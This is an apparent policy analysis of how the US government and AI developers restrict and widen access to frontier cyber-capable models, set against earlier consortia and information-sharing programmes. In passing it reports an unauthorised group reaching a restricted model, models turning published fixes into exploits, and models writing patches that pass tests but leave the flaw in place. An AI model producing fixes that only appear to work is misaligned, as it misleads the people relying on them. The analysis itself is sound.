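The administration has a reasonable case that it is collaborating with developers. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping American AI ahead. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the Black Hat security conference in August that the order was not meant to regulate but to get the technology to defenders quickly and at scale (CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*). In September he said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (CyberScoop). Even if developers are free to refuse, that does not settle whether a short list of partners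 buys time for everyone else.

Developers have also continued to make voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of such commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatures are weak evidence of whether the companies agree with the accord, because a company that agreed would sign, but one that was afraid to refuse might sign too.

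Critics on the left and right say that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that officials now decide what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them, without clear authority from Congress. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in mid-June that the administration had moved to create the kind of licensing regime the order had disclaimed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were deciding company by company whom to include.

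Even some of the president's allies were unhappy, though for a different reason. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His concern was speed, so he would presumably dislike a transparent licensing system just as much.

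One way to test the charge is to ask what a developer loses by refusing. The order itself sets no penalty, but export controls led Anthropic to withdraw a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had not refused to cooperate, however. It had been working with officials since April on the approach behind the order, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The framework itself was not finished until August. The shutdown was therefore not a penalty for staying out of the framework, which weakens the Center for American Progress's description of an administration "punishing companies for not complying". The shutdown did show developers how quickly the government could take a product off the market without a published standard.

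Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clearer case of a company facing consequences for a refusal. Anthropic wanted extra limits on military use of its models. Contract talks broke down, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about military use, not testing or the choice of partners, but it affects what the company can refuse now. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a firm with such a label has little leverage to turn down a "voluntary" request. RUSI also notes that trusted partner status may be commercially valuable, so a developer that refuses could lose business as well as goodwill.

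OpenAI agreed to the government's request and waited 12 days for permission to launch broadly. It said this kind of process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and should not become the long-term default. Anthropic received an order and lost 19 days of sales, then promised the government expanded early access, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. A developer comparing the two cases would probably cooperate.

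"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the power officials used in June, when they decided whether two companies could release their newest models and to whom. It describes the procedure less accurately, because a licensing system normally has an application form, a known standard and some way to appeal, and the June process had none of these. Both cases came before the framework was finished, and the process may since have become more predictable for the companies that have read the framework. A developer whose models fall below the classified threshold may still lose nothing by staying out.

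The pressure matters for operators because, under the order, developers and the government will "collaborate" in selecting partners. If a developer cannot safely disagree, officials have a veto. Anthropic, for example, might have to persuade the White House before admitting 500 rural hospitals. Officials could also use their influence to bring in hospitals that a developer would have ignored. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and an outsider could not detect it without knowing who proposed each partner and who objected.

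Heavy pressure could also reduce what developers share. A legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government thought voluntary collaboration might be at risk if officials acted on government testing that Anthropic believed was inaccurate. A developer in that position might do the minimum and say little about its models' weaknesses.

### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Department of Homeland Security faced a similar selection problem with classified information about cyberattacks. Its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme grew out of a 2011 pilot for defence contractors. The government had lists of technical clues to attacks, such as the addresses of malicious websites, and could not publish them without revealing how it had found them. So it gave them to commercial providers with cleared staff and accredited premises. The providers used the clues to block attacks on their customers without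 showing them the classified information.

In February 2013 President Obama ordered the department to establish procedures within 120 days for expanding the programme to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The department's inspector general reviewed the results in *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). As of May 2014, two providers, AT&T and CenturyLink, were offering the service. Forty organisations from three sectors (energy, communications and the defence industry) were using it, and another 22 companies had signed agreements to join.

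Fifteen months after the president's order, the programme was formally open to 16 sectors but had users in only three. An operator that could not meet the security requirements itself had to buy from one of two companies. The inspector general attributed the slow growth mainly to limited outreach and resources, though routing access through cleared intermediaries can have the same effect. Staff also had to review the clues by hand, which made their quality uneven, so some operators may have stayed away because the service wasn't worth the price. The figures do not show how much each factor contributed, and they are not evidence that the providers tried to keep others out.

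Access to frontier models should be easier to widen than access to classified clues. A leaked clue becomes useless because an attacker who learns that the government has spotted a malicious website will move to another. A developer, however, can offer a model over the internet without giving customers a copy, watch for misuse and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Anthropic's scanning service goes further by sending only the findings. A partner that uses a model to check its own commercial software would not obviously need a clearance, even though the benchmark that put the model in the covered category is classified. If officials do require one, the 2014 figures are a reason to expect few providers and few small customers.

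### A proposal to publish the criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to how the order works. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish function-based criteria for trusted partners. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres to examine how the government evaluates models. These centres are non-profit or university-run and work for government sponsors. Candidates include those at MITRE, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Cleared agencies would still make the final decisions.

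Function-based criteria would select organisations for what they do instead of whom they know. They might cover, for example, companies whose software runs in many hospitals and operators whose failure would cut off a region's water. Amazon and Microsoft would surely qualify, and the resulting list might contain many of the same names as the present one. But if the criteria were published, a water utility could see whether it qualified, and Congress could ask why a qualifying organisation had been left out. Publication would also make it possible to compare the list with a stated standard, which any numerical test of selection requires.

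The case for outside assessors starts from the federation's objection that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the problem, since the Treasury and CISA help develop the benchmark, but the federation is right that nobody outside the government checks the result. The research centres do not rely on developers' money, so they have no stake in whether a given model is covered. However, they depend on the Defense Department, and some already work for the agencies whose methods they would examine. They may be good at catching technical errors but less willing to say that their sponsor has made a bad decision.

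Assessors would cost money and take time. The federation replies that the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. That addresses the cost better than the delay. The government's review lasts up to 30 days, and an extra assessment would have to fit inside it or push the release back. The partner criteria should cause much less delay, because NIST could write them once and apply them to every later model. An organisation could even qualify before a developer releases its next model.

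Secrecy is a harder objection, because officials may fear that published criteria would show attackers which organisations have the model or reveal what the government thinks the model can do. De Mooy points to export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds such as encryption key length, so that companies knew their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. More recently, the EU has set out in published law its AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. Neither example requires a list of names. NIST could publish the criteria, the number of partners in each sector and the number of applicants turned down, and keep names secret where disclosure would make an organisation a target.

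## Does a short list protect those left off it?

A water utility can benefit from a frontier model it never gets to use, as long as its software suppliers have it. Supporters of narrow access count on this effect. Their best argument has four premises:

1. The model could do serious harm if someone misused it.
2. Each additional user adds to the risk of misuse or leakage.
3. A few large vendors maintain the software that nearly everyone runs, so their fixes also protect organisations without the model.
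4. The restriction ends before attackers have a comparable model, which leaves everyone else time to prepare.

If all four are true, a short list kept for a short time probably protects outsiders better than wide access would. But a utility gains nothing from the list if no vendor is fixing its software, and it will be unprepared if attackers catch up early. The argument also concerns only the length of the list, so it applies equally to a list of 50 organisations that happen to know the developer and a list of the 50 that matter most.

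### Misuse and leaks

Mythos Preview could clearly do harm. Anthropic reported in May that it was the first model to complete both cyber ranges run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). These are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. Mythos Preview also built an exploit against wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker host a convincing fake of a bank's website.

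In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) replied that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws and that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. If so, withholding it achieves little, because attackers can find the same flaws with models already on sale. British officials who tried several models on government code reached a similar view, at least for scanning. They found that many frontier and near-frontier models performed comparably when used with well-designed tools.

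But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Anthropic accepts that public models already find large numbers of flaws, but says they are worse at exploiting them. The ranges test exploitation, and AISI ranks the improvement in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen. The danger is therefore a good reason to limit direct, unrestricted use of the model, but a much weaker reason to deny a hospital a list of the flaws in its own code.

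The risk from extra users is easier to quantify. If each user has the same probability *p* of misusing or leaking the model within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident among *n* users in that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented *p* of 0.5%, that chance is about 18% for 40 users and 87% for 400.

Neither assumption is realistic. Users share cloud companies, contractors and security products, so a single breach could expose many of them. That makes incidents fewer than the formula implies, but larger. Users also differ in how much risk they carry. A bank that logs every request is a smaller risk than a firm whose staff share one password. If a developer admits the most secure applicants first, later ones will carry more risk.

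In the best-known leak, an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview in April, partly because one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). The group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess where the model was. It kept using the model, though reportedly not for attacks. Cutting the partner list from 40 to 10 would not have kept this group out, because the leak did not come from a partner.

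A developer can also reduce *p*. If *p* fell to 0.05%, 400 users would carry the same 18% risk as 40 did before. The scanning service that Anthropic opened to enterprise customers in August takes this approach, because customers receive findings but cannot steer the model towards an attack. This weakens the case for a short list considerably, since the developer can give many more organisations the results while keeping direct access narrow.

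### What vendors and maintainers have fixed

Project Glasswing is the best available test of whether fixes made by a few organisations protect everyone. The partners scan their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects and reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain them, so the results come in two parts.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A rural hospital gets those fixes by updating the browser. However, outsiders cannot check most of the partners' work. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's public figures do not include the flaws that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco find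 and quietly patch in their own products.

Open-source results are easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and the security mailing list Openwall (2026) preserved the figures from May:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

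After seven months, only about 12% of reported flaws had a known patch, up from about 6%. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, is much harsher. Garrity counted 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". He found that just 15 fixes had appeared since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

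The figures are accurate, but some of the conclusions do not follow. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, its list of individual findings, whereas the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, as Cornelißen explains. The two counts show very different trends. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded the wider count at 421 in September, so it rose by 208 while the ledger's count rose by 15. Fixing was slow but had not stalled. Dividing by 37,966 is also unfair to the maintainers, since nobody has yet told them about most of those candidates.

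*About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 therefore points to poor bookkeeping more than to delay, though Garrity treated it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity has better evidence of delay in 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

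His criticism of the quality of the reports is stronger. Anthropic says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and the figure includes real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and has a reason to be provocative, but Anthropic has at least as much reason to present its own results favourably.

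Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down. So for volunteer-run software, giving more people the model would mostly add to the reports waiting for the same few volunteers, which supports narrow access to some extent.

Owners of private code have patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws with a model that was already public. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies repairing their own code. The comparison with 97 open-source patches is rough, since the flaws differ and open-source maintainers usually have 90 days before details become public. Still, it suggests that organisations able to repair their own software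 should get early access, even if they are not famous vendors.

### The UK government's hackathons

The British government tried this on its own software. Its cyber coordination centre ran weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations scanned their public code with frontier models. According to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the teams identified 407 weaknesses in a month and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and all the critical ones have been fixed.

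One flaw was in the automated process for deploying a major government service. A stranger could make the government's system run code by putting it in a comment on a proposed code change, which might have exposed passwords and allowed wider tampering. The government had set up this process itself, so no fix by Microsoft or Mozilla would have removed the flaw.

One team passed each project through six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's work, and a person then checked every line before passing anything on. Specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre helped the teams. The £32 price excludes this labour. The organisers concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". The scans covered only public code, so they are weak evidence of how well this would work on the private systems inside a hospital.

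### Who gains little from upstream fixes

Organisations whose weaknesses lie outside current vendor software gain least from a short list of vendors. Armadin, a security company that attacks its clients' live systems to find weaknesses, reported that vendor advisories and other outside sources would have missed 88% of the critical and high-severity weaknesses it found (Mascellino (2026), in *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories*). Of the critical findings in that group, 67% were in software the clients had written themselves. Another 24% came from unsafely configured vendor products, such as administrative consoles left open to the internet.

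Armadin sells these tests and did not disclose how many clients it had tested. Its clients also probably write more software than a community bank does, so upstream fixes may help the bank more than Armadin's figures suggest. The bank could still have a badly configured console, but it may not need a frontier model to find the problem, since an ordinary scan and a competent technician will often be enough.

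Old systems are a different problem because nobody upstream will write the patch if a supplier has gone out of business or stopped supporting, say, a pump controller. OpenAI says many of the teams protecting essential services defend "complex and often aging systems" without a large company's budget or expertise.

An upstream fix can harm operators who install updates late, because the published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. An October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test of this with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Mozilla had published fixes for Firefox but not yet shipped them to users, and the model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Even a hospital that updated on the first possible day would have been exposed for a while, and one that updated every three months would have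 been exposed for much longer.

Vendors' fixes therefore protect outsiders, but mainly those who run current versions of popular software and update quickly. Many of the operators governments worry about most do not fit that description.

### How long the head start lasts

A defender's head start runs from its first working access until attackers have a comparable model. Researchers usually estimate that end date from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Attackers can remove the safeguards from such a model, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published.

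On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research found a gap of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

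If the October estimate applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, attackers would have had a comparable open model between about 7 October and 7 November. The head start then depends on when each group got access:

| Who got access, and when | Estimated head start |
|---|---|
| Glasswing's launch partners, 7 April | 6 to 7 months |
| The organisations that joined in June | Just over 4 to just over 5 months, less the time needed to pass security checks |
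| Enterprise customers using Mythos 5 to scan their code, 21 August | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Applicants to the expanded verification programme, 6 October | A day to a month, less the time needed for approval |

These dates are only a guide. The gap measures how far open models lagged on average tests, and AISI warned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. If that jump is unusually hard to copy, everyone has longer. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. On the other hand, AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its tests to get the best out of them. Attackers may also misuse a closed model, as the April leak showed they could.

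An attacker who waits for the open model also pays less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier version, and roughly $85 with the closed models it was catching up with.

Defenders cannot use the whole head start. By convention, software makers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and users then need time to install the patch. A partner that found a flaw in May could leave users two or three months to update before November. An organisation that started scanning in late August would have been unlikely to get the flaws it found patched by then.

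So the fourth premise probably held for the launch partners and failed for many of those who came later. Each extra month on the waiting list shortens an outsider's head start, because attackers keep making progress while the restriction is in place. Narrow early access for vendors, followed by a quick expansion, would fit the argument better than a list that stays short.

### Permission and the ability to use it

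Organisations also need more than permission to use a frontier model. Community banks mostly run other companies' software. In the *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide*, written for the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), Dortch (2026) says they lack the developers and software teams that large banks have.

Even good engineers cannot leave the repairs to a model. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards that vetted defenders receive, to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They varied the instructions and how freely the models could work, from a single attempt to open exploration. Few patches met the standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without breaking anything else. Some passed the tests but left the underlying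 flaw in place. These flaws were unusually hard, so models may do better on routine ones, but a utility with no programmer would struggle to tell a good patch from a bad one.

Small operators received offers of help in 2026. The largest was OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which OpenAI announced on 3 September and valued at $1 billion. It provides credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Frontline Cyber Defense After Models Surface Zero-Day Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends recipients to use the support over about six months, starting in the United States.

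| Group | Offers in 2026 | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rural hospitals | A training pilot that may reach public hospitals; products from security vendors | Suppliers control much of their software |
| Community banks | OpenAI credits, on application; guidance from ICBA | Few developers |
| Local utilities | OpenAI credits, on application; earlier help for water systems; the training pilot | Ageing systems and small IT teams |
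| Open-source maintainers | Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic; scans on request | Time to check reports and write patches |

Crowdfund Insider's list of priority recipients includes utilities, community banks and maintainers but no hospitals. Public hospitals may get help through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information among public organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* lists public hospitals and utilities among the centre's members. OpenAI is working with the centre to train state and local defenders to use its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A private rural hospital might qualify for neither the credits nor the training.

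The announcements are also easier to count than the results. OpenAI warns in its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timetable. OpenAI told SecurityBrief Asia that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had been approved for Daybreak access by September, but these included security firms, defence organisations and police. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools.

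Small organisations may have more trouble finding someone to check scan results than getting enough credits. Spread over 200,000 organisations, $1 billion is $5,000 each, while the British hackathons used about £1,400 in tokens per organisation. A small utility with little code of its own could probably do a useful scan with its share. OpenAI's earlier help for American water systems is encouraging. After a series of attacks, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical assistance, and teams that accepted developed patches and confirmed that they worked without interrupting the water supply.

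Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for maintainers, partly to patch urgent flaws and partly to automate scanning and patching. It is starting with a few large grants, so a volunteer with a small project may wait some time to benefit.

Security vendors can supply the missing staff. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Daybreak partners that include consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG and product companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Fortinet. They use the models to find and check flaws and to help customers fix them. The partner keeps access to the model, agrees the limits of each job with the customer and reviews what the model finds.

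Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into other companies' security products. This keeps the number of direct users small, as advocates of narrow access want, and a hospital with no security engineer may benefit more from such a product than from its own account. But a vendor could reserve the better model for its most expensive product.

In April, before any of this help arrived, ICBA (2026) approached organisations on the Glasswing list to try to get small banks represented. At about the same time, several big-bank chief executives were discussing Mythos with Anthropic and senior officials at the White House (American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*). Community bankers later welcomed the June order. A supplier that serves hundreds of small banks could help all of them by joining early, but the banks would then depend on that supplier to scan the systems they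 use.

### Allied organisations

Organisations abroad can easily get upstream fixes, such as the same Firefox update that American ones receive, but they cannot easily get access to the models. National Technology News' *BT first UK firm to join Anthropic AI security programme* reported that BT, the telecoms company, became the first UK firm in Glasswing in June. That was two months after the American launch partners joined and, by the estimate above, left BT four or five months.

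BT is a sensible choice for a short list because it runs networks that much of the country depends on, says it blocks about four million attacks a day, and sells security services to other businesses. Fixes to its network protect customers who have never heard of Mythos, but they don't secure an old billing system inside a British water company, even if BT provides the company's internet connection.

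The June expansion reached organisations in countries including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to British banks and to financial organisations in the EU, Japan and Canada. Elizabeth Greenberg, a reporter for the news site DIGIT, named Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC among those with access, while Santander and NatWest had it through existing agreements. All five are large institutions. OpenAI began its help for frontline defenders with American operators and plans to extend it to partner countries.

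Allies' access can also disappear for political reasons. In the month that BT joined, the US government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the successor to the model BT had signed up to use. An allied operator therefore has reason to strengthen defences that do not depend on one model, such as staff who can check findings and install patches quickly. The next phase of the British hackathons will add more departments, more models and private code. It could give small public bodies a model and people who know how to use it, though the published plan does not extend to water companies or banks.

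## Voluntary bodies that do public work

Voluntary bodies are consortia, clearinghouses, information-sharing groups and accreditation boards that do public work and that organisations may choose to join. A water utility with no frontier model and no security engineer can still join one that passes on warnings and patches. Governments use these bodies because they bring in expertise that agencies lack, often without new legislation. But the people who run a voluntary body may make decisions that would otherwise fall to an official, such as who hears about a flaw first. Its members may also have little in common with the organisations it is meant to protect.

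What an outsider loses depends on what the body controls:

| Kind of body | What it controls | What an outsider may lose | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing group | Information | Early warning of attacks | Automated Indicator Sharing |
| Contract consortium | Money | Research funds, or the chance to bid | SEMATECH; defence "other transaction" consortia |
| Accreditation board | Certification | The right to sell to customers who require a certificate | The Pentagon's contractor cybersecurity scheme |
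| Clearinghouse | Coordination | A say in which flaws get attention first | Gold Eagle |

### Why members may prefer a small club

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan analysed goods that a group can share while keeping others out, such as a swimming pool. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, so members welcome newcomers until the crowding outweighs the saving.

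Suppose a body costs *F* a year to run and its *n* members split the cost equally. Each member gets a benefit worth *b*, but crowding reduces everyone's benefit by *c* for each member. One member's net gain is then *b* − *F*/*n* − *cn*, which is largest when *n* is the square root of *F*/*c*. The members' combined gain is largest when *n* is *b*/2*c*. In this model, *b*/2*c* is larger whenever the body is worth joining, so members prefer a smaller body than the one that would maximise their combined gain.

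Suppose, using invented figures, that the body costs $1 million a year, the benefit is $50,000 and the crowding cost is $100. Each member gains the most, $30,000, when there are 100 members, and the total gain is $3 million. With 250 members, each gains only $21,000, but the total is $5.25 million. Admitting 150 more organisations would therefore raise the total gain by $2.25 million but leave each of the original 100 members $9,000 worse off.

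In a security programme, crowding might slow support or make a leak more likely. A member may also lose a commercial advantage when a competitor joins. Officials should count a leak as a harm to the public, but much of the lost advantage moves from one firm to another. Members count both, so they have a reason to keep the club even smaller.

Small clubs are less of a worry if outsiders can form their own, just as families shut out of one pool can build another. Operators cannot build their own version of a clearinghouse that relies on the NSA's knowledge or on a model that only one company has. An entry fee might help, since in the example $6,000 from each newcomer would fully compensate the original members. But a small utility might not have the money, even if joining would later save it more than that.

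Open clubs have the opposite problem, free-riding. Suppose that reporting an attack costs a company $2,000 in staff time and is worth $500 to each of the club's 100 members, including the company. The report would be worth $50,000 in total, but the company would lose $1,500 by making it. If every member reasons this way, nobody reports attacks, even though the members would be better off if everyone did.

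### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. The free service lets computers exchange technical clues to attacks without waiting for a person to write a report. CISA, which runs it, removes irrelevant personal details and passes the clues to the other participants. Companies could receive clues without sharing any. In 2018 Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were sharing clues through the service. Many more were receiving them.

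The number of participants later fell from about 300 in 2020 to about 135 in 2022, the lowest level since 2017, and the number of clues shared fell by 93%, according to the department's inspector general in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024). One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

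This is a clear case of low take-up. The service was free to join, and the inspector general did not find that members had kept others out. Free-riding explains why so few companies contributed, but not why membership suddenly dropped. An organisation that only receives information has no reason to leave a free service unless the information has stopped being useful. The fall in volume also shows that an open information-sharing body can be fragile when a few contributors supply most of what it shares.

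### SEMATECH's dues

SEMATECH was a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half from the members and half from the Defense Department. Members paid 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, as Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow describe in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996).

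The minimum and maximum payments favoured large firms. A chipmaker with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of that, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. Smaller companies complained that they could not afford to join a consortium that their taxes helped to fund. T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, also objected that members got first access to manufacturing equipment developed with SEMATECH's support. Competitors outside the consortium would have had to wait for the same machines, much as organisations outside Glasswing waited for Mythos.

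SEMATECH therefore shows some exclusion by price, though no rule barred small American firms. The harm to these firms is harder to measure. The consortium soon put much of its effort into helping equipment makers, whose better machines eventually reached non-members too, just as a browser patch written by a company with early access reaches users without it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *Lessons Learned from SEMATECH* (1992) that the consortium had helped improve the industry's technological position. That is a good result for the public money, but it does not answer Rodgers's objection, because an industry can advance while some of its smaller firms fall behind.

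Membership was also not valuable enough to keep every company. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH led its members to spend about 9% less on their own research, which suggests that they were sharing the cost of research they would otherwise have duplicated.

### Defence consortia with low dues

The Pentagon also uses consortia to award prototype contracts. These contracts can take the form of "other transactions", agreements outside most of the usual procurement rules, which can be quicker and more attractive to companies that do not normally work for the military. The Pentagon often signs one such agreement with a consortium, whose manager sends requests for proposals to the members. A company that has not joined may never see these requests.

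Joining is usually cheap. Many of these consortia charge around $500 a year, which even very small firms can afford, whereas SEMATECH's minimum fee would have excluded them. GAO reported in *DOD's Use of Other Transactions for Prototype Projects Has Increased* (2019) that spending on prototype agreements rose from $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2016 to $3.7 billion in 2018. In 88% of the agreements, a company that did not typically do business with the Pentagon participated significantly.

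That record does not show exclusion or low take-up, but it has limits. GAO's figures are not specific to consortia, and the 88% is a share of agreements, not dollars. A large commercial company can also qualify as "nontraditional" if it has not recently held certain kinds of defence contract. Low dues let a small firm onto the mailing list, but the firm still needs staff who can write a winning proposal.

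### The Pentagon's accreditation body

Certification gives a voluntary body more power over outsiders, because a company without the right certificate may lose its customers. In 2020 the Pentagon was preparing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which many defence contractors need an outside assessor to confirm that they protect sensitive information. A new non-profit, the CMMC Accreditation Body, was responsible for authorising the assessors. Its board members were volunteers, many of them from the industry, and the Pentagon did not pay for its work.

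The body therefore had to find money elsewhere. In September 2020 it advertised sponsorship packages on its website costing up to $500,000. Critics called this pay-to-play, because sponsors might include companies that wanted to become assessors or would need certificates themselves. The body withdrew the offer, and its chairman Ty Schieber and another board member left soon afterwards.

The episode was a conflict of interest, but nobody showed that a sponsor had received a certificate it did not deserve or that a company had lost one because it would not pay. The Pentagon wanted a public service without paying for it, so the people providing it looked for money from companies with a stake in the results.

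Later problems were more about capacity. The Pentagon estimated that roughly 77,000 organisations would need an assessment by an outside firm, but only a few dozen firms were authorised to do them at the start of 2025. That January its inspector general reported that the department had not made sure assessors met all the requirements before authorising them. Authorising assessors more quickly would shorten the wait for small contractors, but would probably make the checks on assessors less thorough.

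### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The Treasury houses the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record. Officials said it would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws, and that engineers from industry and government would decide which flaws mattered most and help fix them.

It relies on a reporting system that existed long before the order. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has helped people who find flaws work with the companies that must repair them. In 2020 the centre replaced its email-based process with the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where the finder, the vendor and the centre's analysts can discuss a flaw privately before anyone publishes it.

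K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE. The software first checks whether a report describes a real flaw and whether someone has already submitted it. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein says in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that people with ordinary reports should keep using VINCE directly.

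Reporting is open, since the CERT Coordination Center's *VINCE* page accepts reports from people with or without an account. Far less is known about who gets validated flaws early, who works with the engineers choosing priorities, and how an operator can join them. In late July, K&L Gates noted that the government had not published guidance on how companies could take part or how it would set priorities.

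Until it does, existing contacts are useful. K&L Gates advised companies to consider approaching the agencies where they already had "an established relationship". Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* told clients to confirm their contacts at CISA so that they would receive priority alerts if wider distribution began. This is sensible advice for clients of a large law firm, but a rural hospital may have no such contacts and is less likely to have received the advice.

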